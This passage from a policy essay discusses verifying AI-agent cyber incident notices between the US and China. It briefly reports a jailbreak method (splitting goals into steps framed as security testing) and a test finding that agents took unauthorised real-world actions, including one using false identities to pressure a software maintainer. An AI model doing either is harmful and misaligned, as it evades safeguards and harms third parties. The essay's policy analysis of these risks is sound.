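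An attacker could disguise an attack as a security test that went wrong. According to Live Science, the hackers in GTG-1002 got past the model's safeguards by breaking their goals into small steps and presenting them as legitimate security testing. Their logs would therefore have resembled those of a test that had gone wrong. To tell an attack from such a test, investigators would need records from outside the agent, such as the test plan, the list of approved targets, the contract with the testing firm and messages between staff. A government could forge all of these, but it would need help from many people at a private company, any of whom might reveal the forgery.

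Forensic work is quicker when the two sides cooperate, as OpenAI and Hugging Face showed. Governments could begin by exchanging only the times, addresses and commands from the hours of the break-in. Paul Triolo told VOA that a channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work within existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Without such staff, neither side could judge what the other had sent.

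An outside evaluator could be given more access than a rival government and could disclose less of what it saw. But it would be hard to find one that both countries trusted and the developer would let in. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access but chose the period they examined. The US government's testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers will tame AI"). China's private research institutes have no right to see companies' logs.

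The British institute has shown that an evaluator can publish an unflattering account of its own tests. In July 2026, it found that advanced agents had taken unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs. In one case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. But Beijing would probably not accept Britain, a close American ally, as a neutral judge. An institute in a country friendly to both would be more acceptable, though it would need the necessary skills and access.

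Washington may also have made its evidence less persuasive by involving the military. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, in charge of designing how AI developers report breaches and hacks to the government.

Shen Yi of Fudan University told Global Times that cooperation on AI safety need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data (*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). Sharing a hash, the times of an intrusion, or a test plan with the technical methods removed would probably stay within those limits, but sharing complete agent logs from an unreleased model probably wouldn't.

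### "Our AI did it"

A warning channel also gives attackers an excuse. A government could break into a rival's power grid, wait until the rival noticed, and blame a runaway AI agent. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that an aggressor holds back only if it thinks it might get caught, and that AI may make it impossible to identify an attacker with confidence.

Governments can already excuse a hack by blaming criminals or claiming that somebody hijacked their servers, so the channel would not create this kind of excuse. But frequent real accidents make it more believable to blame an AI agent. In 2024, a claim that an agent had broken into a foreign government's website by itself would have sounded absurd, but it no longer does after the Medicare breach.

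Sending a useful notice would also hurt some attackers. If the notice includes the server address, the flaw and the accounts that the agent used, the victim can shut the intruder out. A spy agency that wanted to stay in the network for years would lose its access, so it would have little reason to send an honest-looking notice before the victim found anything. A saboteur who has already turned off the power would lose much less. Victims should therefore give more weight to a notice that arrives before any damage and helps them stop it.

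A government can also check whether the agent's reported task fits the system it entered. In the 2026 accidents, the two were usually related. An agent researching medical spending entered a health statistics portal, and one filling out a practice visa form found the real form. If an agent supposedly taking a mathematics test entered a missile warning network, the government receiving the report would have reason to doubt that it was an accident. An attacker could invent a task to fit its target, but it would have to do so before the operation and keep the story consistent with the developer's other records.

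Governments could also refuse to treat an accident as an excuse. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to the owner of a tiger who "didn’t put a lock on that cage" and is responsible for what it does. Melanie Sisson's narrower proposal, described in The Straits Times, would give humans sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Under such a rule, a government that blamed its AI for such an attack would be admitting a serious failure.

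If accidents were penalized as heavily as attacks, however, honest governments would stop sending notices. A better rule would require the sender of any notice to help stop the intrusion, return or delete what the agent took, and pay for repairs. The victim would have to refrain from retaliating as long as the sender cooperated. An attacker that sent a false notice would then at least have to give up its gains.

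Repeatedly claiming that attacks were accidents would also expose some liars. One accident in a Chinese power grid is believable, but five in a year, all in grids near naval bases, would not be. Looking for such patterns protects a country much better against a long campaign of small attacks than against a single large one.

### Can a voluntary warning work without checks?

Many supporters of confidence-building measures would say that this is too much to expect of a phone line. Harack and colleagues leave such measures out of their study because the measures are "not themselves intended to be verified or verifiable". Erica Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks, thinks that well-designed communication between rivals is often better than none, even without verification. Demanding proof could also prevent any agreement. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told The Straits Times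 that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built", which suggests starting with what both sides can accept now.

The opposing view is that governments will ignore notices they cannot check when those notices matter most. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Channel 4 News that less trust between the two countries makes the situation more dangerous, because people would not know whether a model had gone wrong or somebody had acted deliberately. Two past incidents support this. China did not believe the American explanation that the 1999 embassy bombing was an accident, and the United States did not believe China's innocent explanation for the 2023 balloon.

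Both views are right about different parts of a warning. The victim can use the technical details without trusting the sender, because it can test them at once and then close the flaw. A channel that carried only addresses, times and software flaws would be worth having even without any verification. But the claim that nobody ordered the break-in requires trust. In calm times, the victim may accept it because it has no strong reason to suspect an attack. In a confrontation, an unsupported claim would do very little to persuade the victim, as the crisis figures in the example illustrate.

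The two governments could therefore open the channel without a verification system, as long as they don't rely on the channel to prevent a war. Before any crisis, they would need to agree on what evidence should follow a first warning and who would examine it. Engineers from both countries could practise on a public accident. The Medicare breach would be a good choice because the Australian government has published its emails with OpenAI, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have to reveal a secret. One team could play the developer and the other the victim, to learn which records each would need in order to believe the other.
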